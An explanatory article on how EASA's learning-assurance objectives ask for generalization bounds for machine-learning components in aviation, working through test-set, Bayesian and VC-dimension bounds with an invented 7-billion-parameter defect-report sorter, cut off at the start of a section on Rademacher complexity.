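# Generalization bounds in learning assurance, and whether they can say anything about billion-parameter models

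## What learning assurance asks for

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit, holding with a stated probability, on how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new cases than on the cases its developers had. The idea goes back to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971, and for most of the time since then it belonged to statistical learning theory, the mathematics of why learning from examples works. It now has a practical use in European aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a company that wants approval for a machine-learning component to supply such a bound. This is hardest for the largest models, because the best-known bounds loosen as a model grows more complex, and current language models have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

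### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Conventional avionics software is approved through development assurance, in which engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to lines of code, and test the code against the requirement. A neural network's behavior comes from examples, and nobody can trace a requirement to one of its numerical weights. Testing also provides weaker evidence for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% on the usual measure of how much code the tests cover.

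EASA uses learning assurance to replace the part of the chain that no longer works. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and show "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalization here means adequate performance on operational data that the model has never seen.

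Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm and verification up the right. For machine learning, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, turned the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Developers collect and label data, set the metrics and candidate architectures, train, and evaluate the one trained model that results. They then convert that model for the operational hardware and verify it again there. A separate check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

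The process needs three data sets. Developers fit the model's weights on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and hold back the test set until verification. For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. It also warns that improving the model after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set and require the applicant to build a new one. Cima and colleagues give a similar warning about evaluating several models on the same test set. EASA suggests that low-criticality applications might tolerate some ratio of shared data, but this allowance is unsuitable when the test set will be used to calculate a bound, because the calculation requires cases the model has not trained on.

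### The three objectives

EASA writes its demands as numbered objectives. Many of them, including the three that matter most here, come with "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence the agency currently expects to accept.

Under Objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" at the planning stage, before formal training starts. After training, under Objective LM-14, the applicant "should verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data ..." and keep a record of the evidence. Under Objective LM-09, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test set and documents the result. Engineers use that result in the safety assessment, where they work out how failures of the component could endanger an aircraft.

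EASA adds to LM-09 that the applicant must explain any divergence between the metric in the safety assessment and the one behind the bound. This will come up often with language models, because the quantity that is easiest to bound may not be the one a safety engineer cares about. The bound can also enter the safety assessment directly, because EASA counts LM-04 among the objectives that may produce "derived requirements", which have no clear parent at system level. The applicant must pass all derived requirements to the safety assessment.

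A bound also applies only to a fixed model. EASA does not at this stage accept online learning, in which a model keeps training in service. Developers who shrink a model after training, for example by storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits the hardware, must assess how this affects its behavior. A bound proved for the original model does not apply to the smaller version without further argument.

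### An invented example

In this invented example, an aircraft maintenance organization receives written defect reports from crews and mechanics. It fine-tunes a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, meaning it continues training the model on a smaller, specialized set of past reports that engineers have labeled urgent or routine. The resulting model labels new reports urgent or routine. A failure is an urgent report that the model labels routine.

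An applicant has to decide how to count failures. Suppose that one report in fifty is urgent and that the model misses one urgent report in ten. It then fails on 10% of urgent reports but only 0.2% of all reports, and the applicant could truthfully state either figure. The example uses the stricter count, so a case is an urgent report and the error is the share of urgent reports that the model marks routine. A model that marked every report urgent would have zero error, so a real applicant would also need a limit on false alarms, which the example leaves out.

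The system's level in EASA's classification depends on how the organization uses the labels. If an engineer reads each label, makes every decision and takes every action, the system is at Level 1, assistance to humans. If the software files the reports by itself while an engineer oversees it and can override it, the system is at Level 2, human-AI teaming. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3, advanced automation.

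### The gap in symbols

The *loss* is the score given to one output, usually 0 for right and 1 for wrong. In the example, it is 1 when the model files an urgent report as routine and 0 when it files the report as urgent. The *true error* is the average loss over the distribution that cases come from, including cases nobody has collected, so no one observes it directly. The *observed error* is the average loss on a particular sample, which may be the training set or the test set.

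EASA defines the generalization gap like this:

G(f, D_train) = ‖ E_out(f, m) − E_in(f, D_train, m) ‖

In words, the gap G for a model f trained on the data set D-train is the size of the difference between E-out and E-in. E-out is the "out-of-sample" error, which EASA describes as the expected operational error, and it serves as the true error here. E-in is the "in-sample" error, here the observed error on the training set. The letter m is the error metric, the rule that turns outputs into losses. The double bars remove the sign, so a model that does better in service than in development also has a gap. For safety, only worse performance in service matters, and many of the useful bounds are one-sided.

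The bound itself is a statement about probability:

P( G(f, D_train) < ε ) > 1 − δ, with D_train ~ χ

In words, the probability that the gap is smaller than epsilon is greater than one minus delta, when the training data come from chi. Epsilon (ε) is the tolerance on the gap. Delta (δ), also known as the confidence parameter, is the tolerated probability that the statement is false. Chi (χ) is the input space, the set of all inputs the model could receive. Suppose the invented sorter misfiles 2% of the urgent reports in its training set, and a theorem gives ε = 3 percentage points at δ = 5%. Then the true error is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The observed error has to be added to ε because a model that fails on a third of its training cases can still have a small gap.

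The notation leaves out an assumption about how the data are drawn. An input space is only a set, so drawing data from it also requires a distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. The standard theorems assume that the cases are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that every case is drawn separately from the same distribution. Forty reports about one leaking pump on one aircraft violate this assumption because they are not separate draws. EASA addresses the issue elsewhere in the Concept Paper, under whether the data are representative. But the bound depends on the assumption, and if it fails, the theorem no longer justifies the values of ε and δ.

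### What the probability ranges over

EASA states explicitly that the 95% is a probability over possible data sets of a fixed size, not over flights or individual reports. If a hundred maintenance organizations each drew their own set of reports from the same stream, trained their own sorter and worked out their own bound at δ = 5%, on average no more than five would end up with a false bound. None could tell from its training set alone whether its bound was false.

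So the limit on failures in use comes from the observed error plus ε, and a δ of 5% does not mean that the model fails on 5% of reports or that one flight in twenty is at risk. The limit applies only to the average error. A model with a true error below 5% could still miss every report of a cracked fitting, if such reports are rare enough.

A bound can also be true but *vacuous*, meaning that it is no better than what was known before looking at any data. With losses of 0 and 1, a limit of 100% or more is vacuous, and some well-known theorems produce such limits for neural networks. For language models, the loss is often the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that guessed uniformly among 32,000 tokens would score about 15 bits per token, so a proved limit of 15 bits or more would be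 vacuous for that vocabulary. A bound that is not vacuous may still be too weak to use. For example, a proof that the sorter misfiles at most 60% of urgent reports would not justify dispatching aircraft.

Neither LM-04 nor its anticipated means of compliance sets a maximum for ε or δ. Read literally, the objective could be satisfied with a vacuous bound, such as an error limit of 100%. LM-14 does not prevent this. A measured error far above the bound would contradict it, but that becomes less likely as the bound gets looser, and impossible at 100%. If the applicant calculated the bound from the test set, checking it against the same test set adds no evidence. The protection against a worthless bound comes from the reviewers' judgment and the performance requirements that the safety assessment places on the component.

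### Where the demand came from, and EASA's doubts about it

The demand for bounds grew out of Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), a project that EASA and Daedalean ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its worked example was a system that uses camera images to guide an aircraft's landing. At the time, EASA called the project's report a first major step in defining learning assurance. The project classified the available kinds of bound in a grid, and section 5.3.3 of the report introduced statistical learning theory as a source of guarantees about performance on unseen data. EASA relies on that section in its explanation of LM-04, where it gives the example of a bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a family of models is.

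Citing the same project's 2020 report, EASA concedes that the calculated bounds are often too large for large models such as neural networks, unless the applicant has an "unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out that applicants may rely on sharper bounds "in a foreseeable future", and it mentions compressing the model as one way to get them. Until then, it suggests using testing to obtain a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. This requires a large test set in addition to the training set. It is the most promising part of the text for the 7-billion-parameter sorter, because the calculation does not involve the number of parameters.

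EASA limits which machine-learning components it will accept according to how serious their failure would be. For airborne items, it grades this on a scale called IDAL (item development assurance level), where A is the most serious. For supervised learning, where the training examples carry labels, it will at first accept no components at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, it will accept only level D. One reason it gives for the stricter limit is LM-04, because the methods for producing bounds are even less mature for unsupervised learning. If applicants cannot meet every objective, EASA foresees separate measures to mitigate the remaining risk. It also admits that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

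EASA expected help from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project it had commissioned. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on it for two years. They tried several bounds, first on small models and data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024, two months after Issue 02. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise and gave some confidence that behavior on the test set would persist. For deep neural networks, the calculated bounds were "inconclusive". The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so conclusions drawn with one method did not transfer easily. Some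 measures based on the size of a network's weights correlated negatively with generalization, so they ranked models in the wrong order.

More generally, Galibert and colleagues called guarantees "challenging" because the bounds rest on assumptions about the quality of the data. Tightening ε with a better theorem would not solve this problem, because no theorem can establish that the collected reports resemble next year's. They recommended adding other evidence, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulation under varied scenarios, and conformal prediction, which gives each output a set of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. EASA had hoped that MLEAP would refine its guidance on LM-04 and LM-14, but the project did not produce a bound that an applicant could use for the networks where help was most needed.

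### Where the rules stand in December 2026

None of this is law yet, and EASA states that Issue 02, a concept paper, is not definitive guidance. It can still affect individual projects, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document the agency uses to settle a particular issue with a particular applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that EASA has already done this with several manufacturers. They read LM-04 more broadly than the formula, taking it to involve extensive testing on varied and difficult data, along with theoretical analysis, to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs". A generalization bound cannot show that, because it limits only how often a model fails on average, and only for inputs from the distribution that supplied the data.

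Three pending texts are set to replace or supplement Issue 02. The closest to law is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published by EASA in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to the separate domains of aviation. EASA's public summary of the notice does not mention generalization bounds, but it lists no individual objectives, so the omission does not show whether the notice itself addresses them.

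In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. EASA took comments until August 12, and its consultation page still lists the issue as proposed. The announcement does not mention bounds either. A personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarizes the opening chapters and reports that learning assurance still includes evidence that a model generalizes to situations it has not encountered. This suggests that the purpose of learning assurance has not changed, but it leaves open whether the evidence must take the form of a bound.

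EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group in charge, now lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release will cover only levels C and D. Their summary of the draft describes learning assurance as finding and correcting errors and meeting requirements at the required performance, without the clause on generalization from EASA's definition. This is weak evidence that the standard will omit the clause, because the draft is unfinished and the summary may have left it out.

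The same paper gives some reason to think the demand would remain if the wording changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration has worried that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It has told industry that it wants applicants to define requirements based on, among other things, the model's expected prediction error and a quantitative statement of confidence. These are close to E-out and 1 − δ, though the FAA doesn't use the vocabulary of learning theory.

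EASA's guidance has been moving toward covering generative models. In Issue 02, EASA limited the guidance to machine learning and deep learning for the time being, and left generative AI based on large language models for later, under "hybrid AI". Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides, kept language models in that category. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the technical scope of the November proposal under the heading "From Machine Learning to Generative AI". mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 explicitly includes large language models, and that off-the-shelf models may be acceptable with strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation.

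The invented sorter does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Its fine-tuning on labeled reports is supervised learning, which Issue 02 treats most fully, and its output is one of two labels. But most of what its 7 billion parameters contain came from earlier training on unlabeled text that the maintenance organization never saw. An applicant would have to agree with EASA at an early stage which of the two descriptions applies, because this affects both the highest criticality level open to the project and the data that a bound has to account for.

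## Bounding error with a held-out test set

An applicant who bounds the error with fresh test data can ignore the sorter's 7 billion parameters and the pretraining text that the maintenance organization never saw. The engineers finish training, freeze the model, and only then draw a sample of new urgent reports. The frozen model has some fixed probability p, called the true error, of misfiling an urgent report drawn at random. Each report in the sample is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "miss" with probability p, so the number of misses in n reports follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and p. The model's size and training data affect this distribution only through their effect on p.

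The argument fails for the training set, because training picks the weights that fit those reports. A model that had memorized all of them would show no misses there, whatever its true error. A bound from training data has to allow for every model that training could have returned, which is usually why it depends on the number of parameters.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) presents the test-set bound as a game between a Learner and a Verifier. The Learner may produce a classifier by any method, but must commit to it without knowing the test cases. The Verifier then evaluates the bound on those cases. An applicant could act as the Learner and EASA as the Verifier. According to Langford, the setup's only unverifiable assumption is that the cases are independent draws from the distribution.

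### The exact limit and Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose the model misses k of n reports. The exact limit, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, is the largest true error that would still produce k or fewer misses with probability at least δ:

p_max = the largest p for which Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) ≥ δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n reports the model misses, and the sum is the probability of k or fewer misses. The limit is false only when the sample contains, by chance, unusually few misses for the true p, which happens with probability at most δ.

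Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a looser limit in a single formula:

true error ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Langford's derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average. Applying the inequality to an exponential of the miss count shows that the probability of k or fewer misses is at most e^(−n·KL). The term KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far the observed error q = k/n lies below p. KL is at least 2(p − q)², so the probability is also at most e^(−2n(p − q)²). Setting this last bound equal to δ and solving for p gives the formula.

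Suppose the engineers in the invented example test the sorter on 10,000 urgent reports and it misses 20, an observed error of 0.2%. With δ = 5%, the exact limit on the true error is 0.29%. Hoeffding's formula adds √(2.996/20,000), or 1.22 percentage points, to the observed error, which gives a limit of 1.42%. The table shows both limits for other results on 10,000 reports.

| Misses | Observed error | Exact 95% limit | Hoeffding 95% limit |
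|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.29% | 1.42% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50.8% | 51.2% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same in every row because it allows for the most variable case, an error near 50%. When a model rarely fails, its miss count varies much less from sample to sample, so the exact calculation gives a tighter limit. Safety work deals with rare failures, so the exact limit is nearly always the one to report for a count of right and wrong answers.

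Hoeffding's inequality still has two uses. It holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including partial credit, whereas the binomial calculation needs losses of exactly 0 or 1. (The KL step in the derivation also holds for partial credit and gives a much tighter bound, 0.33% for the 20 misses.) Hoeffding's margin also depends only on n and δ, so an applicant can calculate it before training, when LM-04 calls for a bound and k is still unknown. The applicant could commit to 10,000 test reports and a margin of 1.22 points, then replace the Hoeffding bound with the exact limit after testing.

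Langford wrote the tutorial partly to discourage the common shortcut of reporting the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations. With 20 misses in 10,000 reports, the shortcut's upper end is 0.29%, close to the exact limit of 0.31% at a comparable δ of 2.5%. With no misses, however, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model's true error rate is exactly zero.

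The main drawback of the test-set method is that it needs a lot of labeled data. Since one report in fifty is urgent, the organization would have to collect and label about half a million reports to find 10,000 urgent ones.

### Choosing among models with the test set

EASA suggests bounds from the testing phase, citing *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017). The paper's theorem covers a set of candidate models at once, so it also gives how much looser the bound becomes when choosing among them.

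Suppose that 100 versions of the sorter all have a true error of 0.3% and make their mistakes independently of one another. On 10,000 reports each version should miss about 30, but the version with the fewest misses will more likely than not miss 17 or fewer. An applicant who picked that version and calculated its exact limit as if it were the only candidate would get about 0.25%, which is below the true error. To correct for the selection, the applicant can divide δ by the number of candidates, M. Each limit then fails with probability at most δ/M, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. In Hoeffding's formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). With M = 100, the exact limit for 17 misses rises to 0.35%, which is above the true error. For the sorter with 20 misses, it would rise from 0.29% to 0.39%.

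The penalty grows slowly because M appears only inside a logarithm. For 10,000 cases, δ = 10% and a billion candidates, the formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues adds 6.94 percentage points in the worst case. They also give a figure of 0.49 points, which assumes that the losses have a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If each loss is 0 or 1, a model that is right more often than wrong meets this condition only if its true error is about 0.25% or less, so an applicant who used the smaller figure would be assuming the low error that the test was supposed to establish.

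If the held-out results steer the search, Kawaguchi and colleagues require the count to cover every model the search could have reached, not only those the engineers tried. Repeated testing therefore widens the margin, by an amount that depends on what the engineers learn each time. Suppose a team tests up to five versions on the same 10,000 reports, following a rule fixed in advance for turning each result into the next version. If the team learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, it can reach five models, and Hoeffding's margin at δ = 5% grows from 1.22 to 1.52 points. If it learns the number of misses, each possible number could lead to a different next version, so five rounds can reach about 10^16 models and the margin is 4.5 points. If the engineers read the missed reports, one round is enough to make the sample useless, because there are 2^10,000 possible sets of misses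 and the margin becomes 59 points.

Real teams do not follow a rule fixed in advance, so even these margins are optimistic. They support EASA's warning about reusing a test set. Once engineers have studied the errors on a test set, only a new test set is likely to give a useful bound.

Test cases can also influence the model by accident. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, bases its AI audits on statistical tests with independent samples from a defined domain. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during development, among the common pitfalls the company's auditors have met in practice. For the sorter, an obvious route is the pretraining text, which may include published defect reports. The organization could avoid this by testing only on reports written after the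 pretrained model's release.

### Repeated cases and wrong labels

The binomial calculation treats the 10,000 reports as independent draws. Suppose they describe only 500 defects, each reported 20 times, and the sorter always treats the 20 reports of a defect alike. The 20 misses are then one missed defect out of 500, and the exact limit is about 0.95% instead of 0.29%. With no misses, the increase is proportionally larger, from 0.03% to 0.6%.

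Video is an extreme case of dependent data. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames in an hour, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, and glare that confuses a network in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Langford gives the example of a rain forecast, where independence is a reasonable approximation only for well-separated days. An applicant can deal with the problem by treating each case as one sample, for example by counting one report per defect, or each landing approach instead of each frame.

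Wrong labels cause a different error, because the test measures how often the model disagrees with the labels. In its guidance on learning assurance, EASA mentions labeling errors as a possible source of instability in training, but they also affect the bound. Suppose the engineers who labeled the sample marked one urgent report in 200 as routine. Those reports never entered the set of urgent test cases, and a sorter trained on the same engineers' labels may well misfile all of them. To allow for that, the limit on the true error has to rise from 0.29% to about 0.79%, even if every report the engineers marked urgent was urgent.

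Checking the labels to the necessary precision is hard. To show with 95% confidence that the engineers mislabeled fewer than one urgent report in 1,000, a second team would have to reread a random sample of the routine pile. Urgent reports are 2% of the total, so at that error rate about one report in 49,000 in the routine pile would be urgent. The team would have to reread about 147,000 reports and find no urgent ones. Label quality will therefore limit what many applicants can claim before test set size does.

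### How small an error testing can show

When a test produces no failures, the exact limit is simple to calculate. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives a p of about ln(20)/n, or 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three thousand urgent reports without a miss support a limit of 0.1%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million.

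For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of cases. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure (ln(20)/10^−9). That would take about 340,000 years with a single unit, or a thousand years with a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

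Civil aviation uses targets of this size. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport airplanes. The requirement formally excluded software faults. They do not consider the number excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime it leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

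Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion about testing in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a target failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies of a system with that failure probability were tested at once, the expected time to the first failure would be 114 years. They also considered repairing the software after each failure. Extrapolating from data on one program, they estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

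Slow systems are an exception, because engineers can test them much faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time, but the sorter resembles it, since a computer could run it on years of reports in a short time. However, they also point out that someone must determine whether each answer is correct, and the organization will run out of labeled urgent reports long before it runs out of computing time.

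### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, so one response to these numbers is to take that knowledge into account. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses belief before the test, and updating it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After a billion hours without failure, the chance of another billion is therefore only 50%. An observer can reach a strong conclusion from a short test only by starting with a strong belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours has to more or less believe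 it before the test starts.

They then ask where such a belief could come from. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. This assumes the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software.

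Researchers on software reliability later developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid a further problem, which is that the result can depend on details of the prior that nobody can justify. The assessor states only a part of the prior, such as "I am 90% sure that the true error is at most 0.01%." The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favorable answer. Suppose the assessor wants to be sure that the true error is at most b, is already sure to degree θ that it is at most some smaller value a, and then sees n cases without a failure. The least favorable prior puts all of θ exactly at a and the rest just above b. The assessor's confidence that the error is at most b is then at least

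θ(1 − a)^n / [ θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ]

If a = 0.01% and b = 0.1%, an assessor who starts 90% sure reaches 95% confidence after about 830 urgent reports without a miss, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 3,270, which is more than the classical method requires. If a equals b, the formula gives θ for every n, so successful testing never raises the guaranteed confidence. For testing to help, the prior evidence has to support a lower error rate than the one the applicant wants to claim.

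Even with this reduction in testing, the most extreme targets remain impractical. An assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Some versions of the method start from the probability that a program contains no faults. That may be reasonable for a short program supported by a mathematical proof, but not for a classifier that has just missed 20 reports.

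### Building a system around a weaker component

A system can be safer than its least reliable part, so a learned component may not have to meet the system's safety target by itself. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using the bound on a classifier's error in the hazard analysis to calculate the probability of a hazard, which engineers then compare with a tolerable rate. They argue that this could give machine learning a stronger safety case than conventional software, for which engineers usually don't calculate failure probabilities. They do not provide a worked example of a system.

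The CoDANN project considered a similar route for its camera-based landing system. According to Cima and colleagues, its 2020 report discussed how generalization guarantees, supported by runtime monitoring and filtering, would fit into a safety assessment. Monitoring checks that the input resembles the data the model was developed for. Filtering combines successive outputs so that one bad frame does not move the aircraft. With both in place, one can argue from an error rate per frame to a failure rate per flight hour.

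An example with invented numbers shows how such an argument depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. Suppose a test limits the error to 0.1% of frames and the camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so that up to 36 frames an hour are wrong. The filter ignores any error that lasts fewer than five frames. If errors were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 10^−15, and the system would fail about 4 times in 100 billion hours, which would easily meet the aviation target. But if each wrong frame had a 50% chance of being followed by another, runs of five wrong frames would begin about once an hour. Both calculations use the same error rate per frame, so a bound on that rate cannot show which is right.

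Redundant components raise the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Two neural networks trained on the same reports have even more in common than those versions did.

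An applicant can avoid assuming independence by freezing the whole system and testing it as one unit. For the landing system, each test case would be a complete approach, and 3,000 separate approaches without a lasting error would support a limit of 0.1% per approach. For the sorter, the organization might add a fixed list of words, such as "smoke" and "crack", that always flag a report as urgent. If the list catches 15 of the 20 missed reports, the combined system has missed 5 of 10,000, and its exact limit is about 0.11%. The engineers must write the list before they see the test reports.

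Converting the limit to flight hours requires numbers from outside the test. If the organization receives one urgent report for every 1,000 flight hours, the original limit of 0.29% corresponds to at most 2.9 missed reports per million flight hours. If a later inspection catches 99% of the defects behind those reports, at most 2.9 per 100 million hours remain undetected. The 99% figure needs separate evidence from defects that the sorter missed, because a defect that a mechanic found hard to describe may also be hard for an inspector to find.

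## Bounds from the size of the model class

The sorter cannot learn from urgent reports that are held back for testing. A bound calculated from the training data does not require holding any back, but it has to account for every model that training could have returned.

Suppose 1,000 models label ten reports by flipping coins. Each has a true error of 50% and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does. A training procedure that returns the model with the fewest mistakes would then return a coin-flipper with an observed error of zero, the same score a good model could get. The score is unreliable because training had so many models to pick from. The set of models that training can pick from is called the *hypothesis class*.

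For a class of M models, the calculation is the same as for choosing among M candidates on a test set, with δ divided by M in Hoeffding's formula:

true error ≤ observed error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the *union bound*. For the coin-flippers, it gives a margin of 70 percentage points at δ = 5%, enough to cover the true error of 50%. A guarantee that holds for every model in the class on the same sample is called *uniform convergence*.

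The sorter also belongs to a finite class, because a computer stores each weight in a limited number of bits. With 16 bits per weight, 7 billion weights have 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 78 billion. If the organization fine-tuned all the weights on 100,000 urgent reports, the margin would be about 62,000 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about four trillion urgent reports.

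### The VC dimension

The union bound counts two models separately even if they label every report alike, and it gives no bound for a class with infinitely many models. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by counting patterns of labels instead of models. On n reports with two possible labels, even an infinite class can produce at most 2^n patterns. A class *shatters* a set of cases if it can produce every possible pattern on them, and its *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

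Once the sample is larger than d, the number of patterns grows much more slowly than 2^n. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so it counts patterns on 2n cases. There are at most (2en/d)^d of them, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of this count, d·(ln(2n/d) + 1), does the work that ln M did before. EASA prints a simplified version of the resulting bound:

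gap < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

A common textbook version keeps the "+ 1" and has ln(4/δ) as its last term. The two versions nearly agree when n is far larger than d, but EASA's fails for smaller samples. With a VC dimension of 7 billion and 3.5 billion examples, the first logarithm is zero, and at δ = 5% EASA's formula limits the gap to 0.003%. That limit cannot be right, because a class with that dimension can fit any labels on some sets of 7 billion cases. With even fewer examples, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The textbook version gives 141% for 3.5 billion examples and does not fall below 100% until there are about 19 billion. The VC bound therefore gives no useful guarantee to an applicant with fewer examples than parameters if the dimension is at least the number of parameters.

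### EASA's formula with 7 billion parameters

Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model learned from 15 trillion tokens, every token counts as an independent sample, and the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. Then 2n/d is about 4,286, and its natural logarithm is 8.36. The δ term is negligible, so EASA's formula gives √(7 billion × 8.36 / 15 trillion), or 6.2%.

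The VC dimension of a neural network can be much larger than its number of parameters. For piecewise-linear networks, Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2019 that it is on the order of W·L·log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. With 32 layers and a base-2 logarithm, this is about 7.3 trillion, and EASA's formula gives 83%. With a natural logarithm in the dimension, it gives 78%. Both figures are approximate because the theory leaves a constant factor open. Even 83% is too favorable, because EASA's formula never gives much more than 86% for any dimension, whereas the textbook version gives 108% here. W·L·log W is also only a stand-in for the VC dimension of a language model, whose attention layers use exponentials and are not piecewise linear.

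The next table applies EASA's formula and the union bound to the same network and text. In two rows, the samples are whole documents, each assumed to contain 1,000 tokens.

| Measure of complexity | Unit counted as a sample | Number of samples | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension = number of parameters | Token | 15 trillion | 6.2% |
| VC dimension = W·L·log₂ W | Token | 15 trillion | 83% |
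| VC dimension = number of parameters | Document | 15 billion | 82% |
| Union bound, 16-bit weights | Token | 15 trillion | 5.1% |
| Union bound, 16-bit weights | Document | 15 billion | 161% |

Every row has 7 billion parameters, so the parameter count alone cannot determine whether a bound is vacuous. The choice of sample and the measure of complexity matter as much. The 83% comes from allowing weights of unlimited precision. A finite class of M models has a VC dimension of at most log₂ M, which is 112 billion for 16-bit weights, far below 7.3 trillion.

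The small figures still do not help the applicant. They assume i.i.d. data, but tokens in the same document depend heavily on one another, and handling that dependence takes the methods described under compression bounds for pretrained models. The figures also limit the error in predicting the next token of text like the pretraining data, not the share of urgent reports that the sorter misfiles.

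### Rademacher complexity, norms and margins

The VC dimension describes the worst set of cases that anyone could choose. *Rademacher complexity* uses the inputs in the actual training set:

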